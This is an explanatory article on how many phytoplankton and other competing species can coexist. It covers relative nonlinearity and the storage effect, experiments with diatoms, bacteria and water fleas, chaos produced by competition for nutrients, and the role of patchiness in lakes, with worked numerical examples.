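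The same requirements explain why Johnson and Hastings expect the storage effect to occur more often when species compete for resources than when they harm each other by feeding a shared predator. A nutrient can run short within days, whereas a predator population usually needs time to grow.

### How two species can persist on one resource

Relative nonlinearity does not require species to respond differently to the weather. It can work when the only thing that fluctuates is a shared resource. Armstrong and McGehee illustrated it with two predators that eat the same prey. With their parameters, the predators' growth rates per head at prey density R are

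Predator 1: 0.15R/(R + 50) − 0.1

Predator 2: 0.00099R − 0.11

Predator 1's growth rate levels off as prey becomes plentiful, like a Monod curve, while predator 2's rises in a straight line. Predator 1 needs a prey density of 100 to maintain its population and predator 2 needs about 110, so predator 1 has the lower R* and would win if prey density stayed constant. But above a density of about 116, predator 2 grows faster.

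When predator 2 is established, prey density settles at about 110, which is enough for a rare predator 1 to increase. When predator 1 is established, predator and prey numbers rise and fall in a cycle. Average prey density over this cycle is above 100, because predator 1 gains little from extra prey when prey is already plentiful.

A simplified cycle shows why this helps predator 2. Suppose the prey spends half its time at a density of 50 and half at 250. Predator 1 shrinks at 0.025 per unit of time in the first half and grows at 0.025 in the second, so it has no net growth, although average prey density is 150. Predator 2 responds linearly to prey density, so its average growth depends only on that average and is 0.0385.

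Each predator can invade the other if predator 2's break-even density lies between predator 1's break-even density and the average prey density that predator 1 leaves when alone. Armstrong and McGehee simulated both invasions, and all three populations ended up in the same repeating cycle whichever predator they added in small numbers. They noted that mutual invasion does not prove coexistence, but they had published a proof in 1977.

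More generally, if f(R) is a species' growth rate at resource level R, its average growth is approximately

f(R̄) + ½ f″(R̄) var(R)

Here f″ measures curvature, and the variance var(R) measures how widely the resource fluctuates. The curvature is zero for a straight line and negative for a curve that levels off, in which case fluctuations reduce growth.

The two predators can coexist because each, when common, creates conditions that suit the other. Predator 1 does best when prey numbers are steady but makes them fluctuate, while predator 2 does best when prey numbers fluctuate but keeps them steady. If each instead created conditions that suited itself, whichever became common first could keep the other out.

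A straight-line response is not essential. Armstrong and McGehee chose one to simplify the explanation, and an earlier simulation by the microbiologist Arthur Koch used two predators whose responses both levelled off. Armstrong and McGehee also cite a 1975 proof that any number of species can coexist on one living resource in this way. In the standard model, phytoplankton that share a single, steadily supplied nutrient do not generate such cycles, and the species with the lowest R* wins. The fluctuations would have to come from another source, such as storms that stir up nutrients from deeper water.

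### Experiments on diatoms

Experiments need to distinguish mechanisms that slow exclusion from those that prevent it. *On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity* explains Chesson's terms for the two. Equalising mechanisms slow exclusion by making competitors more evenly matched. Stabilising mechanisms help a species more as it becomes rarer, which can prevent exclusion. A strong test would therefore start each species at low numbers and compare fluctuating conditions with constant ones that have the same average.

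Descamps-Julien and Gonzalez (2005), in *Stable coexistence in a fluctuating environment*, reported that two diatoms coexisted in an experiment with periodically changing temperature. Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *A simulation-based approach to modern coexistence theory for empirical applications*, reanalysed the experiment and agreed that persistence depended on fluctuations. But for one of the diatoms, the largest contributions from fluctuations were a curved response to temperature itself and an interaction between the effects of variation in temperature and variation in competition, neither of which was on the standard list of mechanisms.

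When a species' growth responds to temperature along a curve, its average growth at 15 °C and 25 °C differs from its growth at a steady 20 °C. Unlike relative nonlinearity in competition, this effect alone is equally large whether the species is rare or common, as long as the temperature cycle stays the same. It can make two species more evenly matched, but for them to coexist, something else has to help whichever one becomes rare.

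Siegel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Phytoplankton competition and resilience under fluctuating temperature*, studied competition between the marine diatoms *Phaeodactylum tricornutum* and *Thalassiosira pseudonana*. At constant temperatures, *P. tricornutum* usually won in cooler water and *T. pseudonana* in warmer water. The researchers kept mixed cultures for ten days at the temperature where neither species had an advantage (18.6 °C with plentiful nitrogen, 25.2 °C with little). They then alternated warm and cool days for 20 days and returned the cultures to a constant temperature for ten more. They tested 17 sizes of fluctuation, from 1.4 °C to 11.4 °C above and below the starting temperature.

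The ratio of *T. pseudonana* to *P. tricornutum* stayed nearly constant until the temperature fluctuations exceeded ±8.2 °C with plentiful nitrogen, or ±5.9 °C with little nitrogen. Beyond these thresholds, the proportion of *T. pseudonana* increased. In the low-nitrogen cultures with the largest fluctuations, a single hot day killed *P. tricornutum*. Once the temperature was constant again, the proportion of *P. tricornutum* tended to increase in the cultures where both species had survived, so the original ratio did not simply return.

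Siegel and colleagues describe the initial balance as stable coexistence, but their results do not show recovery from rarity. They started cultures with the two species in ratios of 1:2, 1:1 and 2:1, and each mixture roughly kept its starting ratio for the first ten days. Two species with equal growth rates and no tendency to return to a particular ratio would do the same. In the high-nitrogen cultures, they also diluted the water to keep the cells growing exponentially, so the species probably competed little for nutrients.

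The fluctuations did slow replacement. At a constant temperature 1.5 °C from the balance point, the ratio changed by half within ten days. Alternating temperatures had to swing by more than 8.5 °C either way to change it as quickly. The paper attributes this to each species storing gains made in favourable periods. But warm days favouring one species and cool days favouring the other will partly cancel out even without a storage effect, as in the earlier example of warm and cool spells. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fluctuations delay replacement, but not that they produce stable coexistence.

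### When the average is enough

In *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment*, Abreu, Andersen Woltz and colleagues found that fluctuations did not help two competing species of bacteria coexist. They grew mixed cultures for 24 hours at a time, then transferred a small part of each to fresh medium. Greater dilution discards more cells, so it acts like a higher death rate. At tenfold daily dilution, the slow-growing *Pseudomonas veronii* excluded the faster-growing *Pseudomonas putida*. At ten-thousandfold dilution, *P. putida* won.

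When the dilution alternated between the two levels, only one species survived, and which one depended on their starting proportions. The same happened at a constant dilution equal to the average of the two.

*P. veronii* did coexist with another fast-growing bacterium, *Enterobacter aerogenes*, when dilution alternated between levels at which one or the other would have won. The two also coexisted at the constant average dilution, so the fluctuations weren't needed for coexistence. In a culture of all three species, alternating between tenfold and hundred-thousandfold dilution had the same outcome as a constant thousandfold dilution. These averages are geometric because the equivalent death rate depends on the logarithm of the dilution.

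A linear, additive model predicted these results. Abreu and colleagues varied only the death rate, so their experiments do not rule out storage effects when temperature or nutrient supply changes. They do show why a control held constant at the average condition matters. If two species coexist under fluctuating conditions but not at either extreme, the fluctuations may still not be the cause, because the species might also coexist at the constant average.

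### Irregular nutrient pulses

Hamer, Matthiessen and colleagues (2022), in *Maintenance of Intraspecific Diversity in Response to Species Competition and Nutrient Fluctuations*, tested whether irregularly timed nutrient fluctuations help phytoplankton stay diverse. They expected the diatom *Chaetoceros affinis* to do well when nutrients were plentiful and the alga *Emiliania huxleyi* to do well when they were scarce. Each species began with nine genetically distinct strains, or genotypes.

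The researchers kept 90 bottles for 91 days. They moved some of the cells in each bottle to fresh medium either every seven days or at irregular intervals of seven, four and ten days. They grew the species together and separately, and used three ratios of nitrogen to phosphorus.

Neither regular nor irregular nutrient pulses consistently preserved more genotypes. The effects of timing and nutrients differed between the species, and *C. affinis* responded most strongly. Under some conditions, a species kept more genotypes when its competitor was present. Every bottle received nutrients in pulses, so the experiment cannot show how either schedule compares with a constant supply. Hamer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with regular pulses in which two phytoplankton species coexisted while the number of genotypes fell rapidly. Fluctuations that help two species coexist may therefore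 do little to preserve the genotypes within each species.

### Water fleas in changing temperatures

*The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors* reports the most detailed recent experiment with animal plankton. Each of 46 glass jars started with three newborns of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and three of *Daphnia pulex*, reduced to two of each after eight days. Fifteen jars stayed at a constant 17 °C, 16 switched between 14 °C and 20 °C every week, and the other 15 switched between 10 °C and 24 °C. All three treatments averaged 17 °C. The experiment lasted 55 days for half the jars and 69 for the others, with regular counts of both species.

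*D. pulex* outnumbered *D. magna* throughout, but by less when the temperature fluctuated. The researchers fitted a competition model to the counts to find out why. In constant conditions, each *D. magna* reduced the growth of *D. pulex* about 2.2 times as much as another *D. pulex* did. With the largest fluctuations, *D. pulex* limited its own growth more than *D. magna* limited it, which makes coexistence easier. In every temperature treatment, *D. magna* limited its own growth about 4.5 times as strongly as *D. pulex* limited it.

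| Result from the fitted model | Constant 17 °C | Alternating 10 °C and 24 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Median equilibrium number of *D. magna* | 60 | 88 |
| Median equilibrium number of *D. pulex* | 464 | 332 |
| Simulations in which *D. magna* died out | 5.13% | Less than 0.01% |
| Parameter sets that allow stable coexistence | 91% | 99.9% |

The extinction figures come from 100,000 simulations of each treatment, not from counts of jars in which a species died out. Each simulation used slightly different values for the strength of competition, drawn from the range that the data allowed. The 5.13% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about those values. The best estimates allowed stable coexistence even at a constant temperature, so fluctuations made coexistence more secure but probably weren't necessary for it.

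The researchers could not identify the mechanism. The two species may have differently curved responses to temperature, or temperature may have changed the bacteria they eat. They may also differ in how temperature affects the resources they devote to growth and reproduction, an explanation that would not require competition. The fitted model summarises each treatment with a single set of coefficients, so it does not separate the storage effect from relative nonlinearity.

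### How strong are these mechanisms in nature?

Field ecologists can rarely make a species scarce and wait for it to recover, so they usually rely on models. They use long records to estimate how each species' growth depends on the weather and on its competitors. In the fitted model, they make one species rare, let the others reach their usual numbers, and calculate the rare species' growth rate. Repeating the calculation in a constant environment shows how much fluctuations contribute in total. They can isolate the storage effect by shuffling the weather to remove its covariance with competition. To find the contribution of relative nonlinearity, they compare how variation in competition affects rare and established species.

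The comparison with established species is necessary because fluctuations may help or harm every species equally. Johnson (2022), in *Coexistence and complex population dynamics*, compared five ways to do this and found that the choice matters. Estimates from studies that use different methods are therefore hard to compare. The traditional method can give nonsensical results when species differ strongly and unequally in their niches. Johnson tentatively recommends a method that adjusts for differences in generation time.

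Schreiber lists studies that found evidence for the two mechanisms in zooplankton, phytoplankton, prairie grasses, desert annuals, tropical trees, sagebrush and yeasts that live in nectar. According to *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors*, a long-term study of two *Daphnia* species in a single lake found that only one would persist in the long run without variation between years. The paper also cites a comparison of 53 lakes in which those with more variable temperatures had more zooplankton species, although this correlation could have other causes.

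The storage effect can be present in a community but weak. *Weak effect of climate variability on coexistence in a sagebrush steppe community* examined four plant species that had long-lived stages and responded differently to the environment, as the storage effect requires. Competition was slightly stronger in good years, which also favors coexistence, but this covariance between environment and competition was very weak because neither competition nor the species' responses varied much. In simulations, climate variability did not consistently help rare species recover.

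*Reexamining the storage effect* (Stump and Vasseur, 2023) notes that studies measuring several mechanisms often find a weak storage effect, and concludes that variation over time in physical conditions seems unlikely to cause coexistence. But its argument concerns the storage effect, and relative nonlinearity may matter more than ecologists had assumed. *Species coexistence through simultaneous fluctuation-dependent mechanisms* (Letten, Dhami and colleagues, 2018) reports that in simulations of nectar yeasts, relative nonlinearity could be as strong as the storage effect or stronger. The two mechanisms sometimes reinforced and sometimes opposed each other, so a study that measures only one may misjudge whether fluctuations help species coexist.

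## Oscillations and chaos produced by competition itself

In most of the cases so far, the fluctuations came from outside the community, from weather, a flood or a researcher changing the temperature. The exception was Armstrong and McGehee's pair of predators, whose living prey rose and fell in a cycle. In 1999, the theoretical ecologists Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing showed that phytoplankton competing for nutrients can also generate fluctuations, even in perfectly mixed water under constant conditions.

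Huisman and Weissing used the standard model of resource competition, in which the nutrient scarcest relative to a species' needs limits its growth. With one or two nutrients, populations in this model settle at an equilibrium. Scientific American's *Who Will Win?* recounts how Huisman came to try three nutrients. Weissing knew of models of natural selection in which three types replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Huisman tried to model three phytoplankton species that did the same. He succeeded easily and was surprised that nobody had done it 10 or 20 years earlier.

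### One turn of the cycle

In one of their examples, every species has a maximum growth rate of 1 per day and a loss rate of 0.25 per day. A species' R*, its break-even nutrient level, is then a third of its half-saturation constant. The inflow contains each of the three nutrients at a concentration of 10.

| | R* for nutrient 1 | R* for nutrient 2 | R* for nutrient 3 | Nutrient it uses most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
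| Species 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Species 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Species 3 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 2 |

Suppose species 1 is dominant. It uses nutrient 3 fastest and draws it down to 0.25, while the other two nutrients remain plentiful. At that level, a rare species 2 grows at 0.5 per day, or 0.25 after losses of 0.25. Species 3 grows at only 0.2 per day before losses, so its population shrinks at 0.05 per day.

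Species 2 therefore multiplies and pushes nutrient 3 below the level that species 1 needs. But species 2 uses nutrient 1 fastest, and once dominant it holds that nutrient at 0.25. At that level, species 3 grows at 0.25 per day and species 1 shrinks at 0.05. When species 3 takes over, it depletes nutrient 2, for which species 1 is the best competitor. Species 1 returns, and the cycle starts again.

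In each cycle, a rare species passes through one stage in which it shrinks at 0.05 per day and another in which it grows at 0.25 per day. If the stages are equally long, it gains five times as much as it loses, so it recovers from rarity. In the three-competitor model described earlier, the losses outweigh the gains, and populations repeatedly come arbitrarily close to extinction.

The cycle depends on each species being a middling competitor for the nutrient it uses most. If each species instead used most heavily the nutrient for which it had the highest R*, it would limit itself more than it limited its rivals, which favours stable coexistence. If it used most heavily the nutrient for which it had the lowest R*, it would keep that nutrient too scarce for the others to invade, and whichever species established first would exclude the rest.

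### Nine species on three nutrients, twelve on five

Three species on three nutrients do not exceed the equilibrium limit, so Huisman and Weissing added more. In one simulation, they introduced a fourth species after 1,000 days, a fifth after 2,000 and a sixth after 5,000. All six persisted, with oscillations so small that ecologists would probably not notice them in field data. In another simulation, they started with the three species in the table and added another every 250 days until nine coexisted on three nutrients, with populations that fluctuated widely.

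The extra species can persist because the limit applies only at fixed nutrient levels. When those levels fluctuate, species whose growth curves bend differently can all have growth that balances their losses on average, which is a form of relative nonlinearity.

With five nutrients, many simulations produced chaos. Each species rose and fell irregularly within bounds, and simulations that began with almost identical populations slowly diverged until they were no longer correlated. Total biomass nevertheless stayed nearly constant.

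Huisman and Weissing started with five species on these five nutrients and added seven more between day 1,000 and day 5,000. All twelve were still present after more than 250,000 simulated days, or almost 700 years. Each newcomer began at an abundance of 0.1, when common species had abundances in the tens, so at least the newcomers could increase from low numbers. Growth from low numbers is much stronger evidence of coexistence than presence alone. Huisman and Weissing concluded that the paradox of the plankton was essentially solved.

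### What decides between exclusion and chaos

They also tested how the outcome depends on the half-saturation constant of species 1 for nutrient 4, the nutrient that most limits its growth. They ran the five-species model with many values of this constant and plotted the peaks and troughs of species 1 between day 2,000 and day 4,000. In this bifurcation diagram, a steady population appears as a single point at each value of the constant, a regular cycle as a few points, and chaos as a broad scatter.

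| Half-saturation constant of species 1 for nutrient 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Species 1 excludes the other four |
| 0.24 to 0.35 | Chaos |
| Above 0.4 | Mild oscillations or stable coexistence |

The pattern depends on how species 1 ranks against the other four species, whose constants for the same nutrient are 0.22, 0.24, 0.34 and 0.39. When its constant is below 0.2, species 1 is the best competitor for the nutrient that limits it and can keep that nutrient too low for any rival. When its constant is above 0.4, it is the worst competitor and runs short before it can harm the others much. Chaos appears when it ranks in the middle. Huisman and Weissing ran many other combinations and found that chaos generally arises when every species is an intermediate competitor for the nutrients that most limit it.

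### How often would real species do this?

Modelers can find suitable species by trial and error, but a lake receives whatever species arrive. Huisman told Scientific American that most sets of parameters produce a "worthless species" that cannot survive, and that some produce a "superspecies" that eliminates all the others. Schippers and colleagues raised this criticism in 2001, when they gave the model species random characteristics and concluded that chaotic coexistence would be unusual.

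*Towards a solution of the plankton paradox* (Huisman, Johansson and colleagues, 2001) replied in the same year, arguing that the result changes if species arrive at different times and if the model allows a wider range of physiology. In one of its scenarios, species that competed well for a nutrient also needed less of it per cell. Each species would then consume more of the nutrients for which it competed worst, which favours stable coexistence.

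Kenitz, Williams and colleagues (2013) later ran the same model in three sets of 1,000 simulations, each lasting 50,000 days. Five species competed for five nutrients, with half-saturation constants drawn at random from a narrow, medium or wide range.

| Outcome | Narrow range (0.2 to 0.23) | Medium range (0.2 to 0.5) | Wide range (0.1 to 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant species at a time | 47% | 32% | 19% |
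| Oscillations | 17% | 40% | 45% |
| Chaos | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| Oscillations or chaos, not distinguished | 22% | 16% | 19% |

Fluctuations involving all five species were therefore common. The researchers chose the values at random but arranged them so that each species was the best competitor for a different nutrient, which rules out both superspecies and worthless ones. The percentages apply only to such well-matched sets of species and do not measure how often nature would assemble one, so they do not answer Schippers and colleagues' criticism. The simulations also never contained more species than nutrients.

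The table also shows that a single dominant species was the most common outcome when the half-saturation constants were nearly equal. If the differences are small, one species is more likely to be the best competitor overall. This result complicates Huisman's remark to Scientific American that chaos appears when species are "more or less equal competitors".

Another experiment by Kenitz and colleagues addresses the disputed question more directly. They began with five species on five nutrients, then added three random species about once a month for a year, for a total of 36 newcomers. They repeated this 1,000 times with different additions. They counted a species as surviving if its abundance was above 0.0001.

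In communities that began in chaos, 20 to 30 species were present within three months of the last addition. After a year 10 to 15 remained, and after two years most simulations had fewer than five. Communities that began with regular oscillations kept about as many species, so chaos had no special benefit. Where one species had already excluded the others, the number fell below five within about six months. Linking competitive ability to nutrient content, as Huisman and colleagues had proposed, hardly changed the long-term result.

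With random newcomers, fluctuations usually delayed exclusion by a year or two but did not prevent it. As more species arrive, one is more likely to outcompete the rest and end the fluctuations. The twelve species that lasted for 250,000 days show that competition can generate lasting coexistence, but they were a selected set. Kenitz and colleagues emphasise that chaotic communities hold more species than nutrients for as long as two years. That could matter in a lake where new species keep arriving, although the arrivals would then help maintain the diversity.

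### Chaos that comes to an end

Chaos can be temporary even when no new species arrive. Scientific American describes a model in which Huisman and Weissing grouped five species into two trios that shared one species. Each trio could cycle by itself on three nutrients, and the community switched chaotically between the trios. When the trios were very different, one eventually drove the two species found only in the other extinct, usually after about 1,000 days.

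The winning trio depended on minute differences in the starting populations. Changing the abundance of one species by two thousandths of a percent could reverse the outcome. Huisman and Weissing simulated 160,000 competitions with slightly different starting populations and plotted the results, colouring each by its winner. They repeated this over a narrower range, magnifying one part of the plot 25-fold, and found the same intricate mixture of colours. Three years of chaotic fluctuation can therefore end in exclusion without any warning an observer could use.

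Huisman suspected that winter, which kills much of the plankton each year, would often interrupt such a contest before it finished. It is less clear whether the seasons would also suppress the chaos. *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings* found that random changes in water temperature could make a model plankton community chaotic even if it would otherwise have been stationary, but that strong seasonal swings sometimes made it fluctuate regularly instead.

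### The supply of nutrients has to respond

In the standard model, nutrient j enters the water at a net rate of D(Sⱼ − Rⱼ), so the supply increases as the concentration Rⱼ falls. Kenitz and colleagues tested how much this feedback matters by changing the rate to D(Sⱼ − αRⱼ) and varying α between 0 and 1. With α close to 1, all five species persisted, with their abundances fluctuating chaotically. With weaker feedback, the species dominated one at a time in a repeating sequence.

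They then recorded the nutrient supply from a chaotic simulation and replayed it, with a few brief interruptions, to a community that could no longer influence it. The supply was nearly unchanged, but the chaos disappeared. One species dominated at a time, and each cycle took longer than the last. When they let the supply respond to nutrient levels with a one-day delay, all five species continued to fluctuate together. The chaos therefore persists because the supply responds to the plankton, not because of the particular pattern of supply.

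Nutrients that diffuse upward from deeper water behave roughly as the model requires, because they arrive faster when the surface is more depleted. But currents and storms can bring nutrients regardless of how much the plankton have used. Kenitz and colleagues therefore expect chaos from competition mainly in isolated, weakly mixed water, such as the deep layer of phytoplankton beneath the nutrient-poor surface of some oceans in summer. They think competition and physical variability together determine diversity in other waters.

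The species must also differ in the nutrient content of their cells. When Kenitz and colleagues gave all five species nearly the same content, exclusion followed. Moderate differences produced oscillations, and larger ones produced chaos.

### Plankton in a laboratory tank

The best-known experimental evidence of chaos in plankton comes from *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008). The community lived in a plastic cylinder 74 cm high and 45 cm wide, with 10 cm of sediment and 90 litres of water from the Baltic Sea. Researchers kept it at about 20 °C, with constant aeration and 16 hours of light a day. The experiment ran for more than eight years, and the analysis covers 2,319 days, with organisms counted twice a week and 690 data points for each group.

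The researchers sorted the organisms into ten groups: three of phytoplankton, and the rest of bacteria, grazers (animals and protozoa that eat phytoplankton), predators of some grazers, and animals that feed on dead material. Although external conditions were constant, the groups' abundances varied by several orders of magnitude. The three phytoplankton groups tended to peak at different times, which suggests competition. Several groups rose and fell about every 30 days, which is typical of cycles between phytoplankton and their grazers.

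Random disturbances or sampling errors could also produce irregular counts, so irregularity alone does not prove chaos. Benincà and colleagues therefore forecast each group's abundance with a neural network, a type of flexible statistical model. Forecasts a few days ahead explained 70% to 90% of the variation in most groups, but forecasts 15 to 30 days ahead were much less accurate. The network also predicted significantly better than the best linear model, which is evidence that the fluctuations followed nonlinear rules.

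They also estimated the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences between two states grow. A positive exponent indicates chaos. Nine of the series were complete enough for a direct estimate. The nine estimates were very similar and averaged 0.057 per day, a rate at which a small difference doubles about every 12 days. Noise can also make states diverge, so the researchers calculated a second exponent from a fitted model of the whole food web. It was 0.04 per day, with a lower confidence limit of 0.03.

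*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* reanalysed these results to see how far ahead forecasts could explain at least 60% of the variation. This forecast horizon was always short for small organisms but varied widely for larger ones. It was also somewhat shorter for groups with more feeding links to others.

This is good evidence that a plankton food web can be chaotic without disturbance from the weather. The evidence came from a single tank, so replication matters. *Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment* (Telesh, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) reported signs of chaos at several levels of the food web in a yearlong replicated experiment under controlled conditions.

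Benincà and colleagues suggest that fluctuations over 15 to 30 days are well suited to promoting coexistence, and that their results support the chaotic explanation of plankton diversity. The experiment provides much weaker evidence for this explanation than for the chaos itself. It followed groups rather than species, so a group could have persisted while losing most of its species. The three groups of phytoplankton also did not outnumber their possible limiting factors, which included nitrogen, phosphorus, light and several grazers. Because grazers were present, the chaos did not necessarily come from competition for nutrients.

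The experiment lasted long enough to rule out a steady net loss of 0.01 per day in the groups that were still common at the end, because such a loss would have shrunk a population about ten-billionfold in 2,319 days. But the records for diatoms, protozoa and one group of predators contained too many zeros for some of the analyses, which means that these organisms were often too scarce to detect. Chaos and persistence occurred together, but the experiment can't show that one caused the other, because nobody made a group rare to see whether it would recover, or compared the tank with a similar community that didn't fluctuate.

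### Chaotic turnover among hundreds of species

Huisman and Weissing chose their species carefully. More recently, theorists have instead assigned random interactions to hundreds of species to see what usually happens. Many use Lotka–Volterra models, in which each species' abundance directly raises or lowers the growth rates of others. These models don't represent nutrients explicitly.

Calvo, Roig and colleagues (2026), in *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability*, studied a model of this kind that also includes random environmental noise. Its behaviour depends on C, the fraction of possible interactions that are present, and σ, which measures how much their strengths vary. In a large community, the populations are stable if σ√C is less than 1. If half the possible interactions are present, stability is lost when σ exceeds about 1.41. A narrow band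 of chaos lies just beyond this boundary, and past that band the populations in the model grow without limit. Calvo and colleagues estimate that real microbial communities, including those in the human gut, tend to lie near the boundary.

In another Lotka–Volterra model, Mallmin and colleagues found that species continually exchanged places between rarity and abundance, a pattern they called chaotic turnover. Shimada and Kaneko (2026), in *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle*, found similar behaviour in a model with explicit resources. Their microbes live by cross-feeding, which means that they take up chemicals that other species release. The growth rate per head of each species is

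Σᵢ τᵢ bᵢ cᵢ / (1 + Lᵢ + Tᵢ) − cost, where cᵢ = Lᵢ / (Lᵢ + Tᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the species' capacity to take up chemical i, and bᵢ is the benefit of that chemical. Lᵢ and Tᵢ are the community's total capacities to release and take up the chemical, and cᵢ is its concentration. A species with a greater total uptake capacity needs more resources to survive. When species that consume a chemical become common, Tᵢ rises and each consumer gains less from it. The chemical's concentration rises when species that release it become common. The available resources therefore depend on which species are common.

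Shimada and Kaneko simulated 300 species and 30 exchangeable chemicals, with random networks of uptake and release. Some communities settled into an equilibrium or a regular cycle, and the number of species present did not significantly exceed 30. Others showed a limited form of chaos, in which the number sometimes modestly exceeded 30. In the most complex form of chaos, the chemical concentrations varied in many independent ways, and far more than 30 species were often present at once.

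This complex chaos was common when each species took up somewhat more kinds of chemical than it released, and no chaos appeared when species released more kinds than they took up. To test whether the chaos was just a slow approach to equilibrium, Shimada and Kaneko waited four times as long before taking measurements. The share of communities with complex chaos did not fall significantly. They acknowledge that some of the chaos may still be temporary, but if so, it typically lasts a very long time.

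A community could stay nearly unchanged for a long time and then shift abruptly to a different set of species. Almost all of the 300 species appeared at some point in the simulation, but typically none was present throughout.

### Do the species need help to return?

Shimada and Kaneko never let any population in their model fall below 10⁻¹⁶, a floor that represents a small influx of immigrants or mutants. They counted a species as present only above about 10⁻⁸, so a species could repeatedly vanish by this measure and return without ever dying out completely.

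Suppose a population of 1 in the model represents 10¹⁵ cells, the number in the top metre of a one-square-kilometre lake at a million cells per litre. The detection limit would then be ten million cells, and the floor would be a tenth of one cell. A real population at the floor would already be extinct, and only new arrivals could restore it.

The abundance floor does not explain all of the diversity. A species starting from it must multiply a hundred-millionfold before it counts as present, so the changing community must allow it long periods of growth. Shimada and Kaneko report essentially the same results with floors between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁰, so the exact rate of immigration hardly matters. But they did not report simulations in which species could disappear for good.

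Calvo and colleagues note that chaotic fluctuations in their model can drive species extinct. If enough species were lost permanently, the remaining species might no longer generate the fluctuations that let rare species return.

Huisman and Weissing's twelve species persisted without immigration after day 5,000. In Shimada and Kaneko's communities, chaos gives rare species chances to recover, but the population floor keeps them from dying out before they can. *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026) reports a related dependence in a model with random fluctuations across many habitat patches, where coexistence was easiest with a small but nonzero rate of movement between patches.

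## Patches, currents and incomplete mixing

Most of the models so far treat the water as perfectly mixed. In 1970, the ecologists Peter Richerson, Richard Armstrong and Charles Goldman proposed that many species coexist because real lakes are patchy. In Castle Lake, California, they found phytoplankton species unevenly spread through the water. They suggested that a lake contains many patches at any moment, each favouring a different species. A patch lasts long enough for the favoured species to become more common there, but mixing destroys the patch before the other species die out. They called this contemporaneous disequilibrium, because competition is unfinished in many patches at the same time.

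### How long patches need to last

The argument requires patches to last at least several days, but less time than exclusion takes. Turbulence disperses a patch of width L in roughly L²/K, where K is the horizontal diffusivity, a measure of how fast cells spread sideways. If K is 1 square metre per second, a patch 100 metres wide disappears in under three hours, too soon for any species to gain much. A patch 1 km wide lasts about 12 days, and one 3 km wide lasts about 104 days. In real water, K tends to be larger for larger patches, so big patches disappear sooner than they would if K were constant.

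If the favoured species outgrows its rival by 0.1 per day, the ratio between them changes about threefold in 12 days and more than 30,000-fold in 104 days. In this example, patches about a kilometre wide would suit the hypothesis because they would last long enough to differ visibly but not long enough for one species to take over.

These time scales explain why a lake might look patchy and diverse at a given moment. But as with Hutchinson's seasons, interrupting competition does not by itself stop a species from losing overall.

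### What patchiness has to do for a rare species

Let r be a species' growth rate per head in one patch, and N its density there. Across a set of equal patches, its total population grows at a rate per head of

r̄ + cov(r, N/N̄)

The bars mark averages across patches. The first term is the growth rate the species would have if it were equally dense everywhere. The second term is positive if the species' cells are concentrated where they grow well. Movement between patches neither creates nor destroys cells, so it does not appear in the formula, but it affects the second term by evening out the densities.

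Patchiness alone therefore does not help a rare species. If its cells gather in places that are no better for it than others, the covariance is zero. A satellite picture of a patchy bloom cannot show that the patches help species coexist.

### Two patches with different amounts of exchange

Suppose a lake consists of two equal patches. The per-cell growth rate in each patch is E − F, where E is the growth rate without competition and F is the total number of cells in that patch, in suitable units. For species A, E is 0.50 per day in both patches. For species B, E is 0.40 in patch 1 and 0.58 in patch 2, which averages 0.49, slightly lower than A's. Cells of both species move from each patch to the other at the rate shown.

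| Exchange per day | A's growth rate when rare | B's growth rate when rare | Share of rare B's cells in patch 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.080 | 100% | A alone in patch 1, B alone in patch 2 |
| 0.05 | +0.047 | +0.043 | 79% | Both species in both patches |
| 0.2 | +0.012 | +0.009 | 61% | Both species in both patches |
| 1 | +0.008 | −0.006 | 52% | A excludes B |
| Full mixing | +0.010 | −0.010 | 50% | A excludes B |

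B's growth rate averages −0.01 per day across the patches, but when exchange is 0.05 per day, the concentration of B's cells in patch 2 adds 0.053 per day. B increases only if more than five-ninths of its cells are in patch 2, which requires exchange below 0.4 per day.

When the patches are completely separate, both species survive in the lake, but each patch holds only one of them. Moderate exchange between the patches lets both species persist in each. At an exchange rate of 0.05 per day, species A eventually makes up 67% of the cells in patch 1 and 29% of those in patch 2.

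Contemporaneous disequilibrium involves temporary patches. Suppose that every ten days mixing spreads both species evenly across the lake, after which new patches form, half like patch 1 and half like patch 2. A rare B falls to 0.37 of its starting number in the first kind of patch and multiplies 2.23-fold in the second. Because B is in both kinds at once, its total changes by the average of the two figures, a 1.30-fold increase. A rare A would increase 1.38-fold, so the two species coexist. If the whole lake instead alternated between the two conditions, B's numbers would change by the product of the two figures, falling to 0.82 of the original. Variation in space can therefore keep species together in a model where the same variation over time cannot.

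Contemporaneous disequilibrium can therefore prevent exclusion, but not because of mixing. B increases only if patches last more than about two and a half days, so it would decline if mixing happened every day. Mixing explains why a single sample contains so many species, since it keeps returning each one to patches where it is being outcompeted.

In the permanent version, each patch adds one limiting factor, so two patches can support at most two species at equilibrium. Thirty species would need about thirty patches that differ in the right ways, or fewer patches with several limiting factors in each.

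### If one species is best everywhere

Suppose B's growth rate without competition is 0.49 per day in patch 1 and 0.48 in patch 2, while A's is still 0.50 in both. Once A is established, B shrinks at 0.01 per day in patch 1 and 0.02 in patch 2. However B's cells are distributed between the patches, its overall growth rate is a weighted average of these two negative rates, so it is negative too. Slow exchange between the patches can delay A's arrival in one of them, but B declines there once A is established, and A eventually excludes B from the whole lake, as it would from a single bottle.

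*Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* lists spatial heterogeneity among the stabilising mechanisms, which let species recover from low numbers. This classification is right only if different places favour different species.

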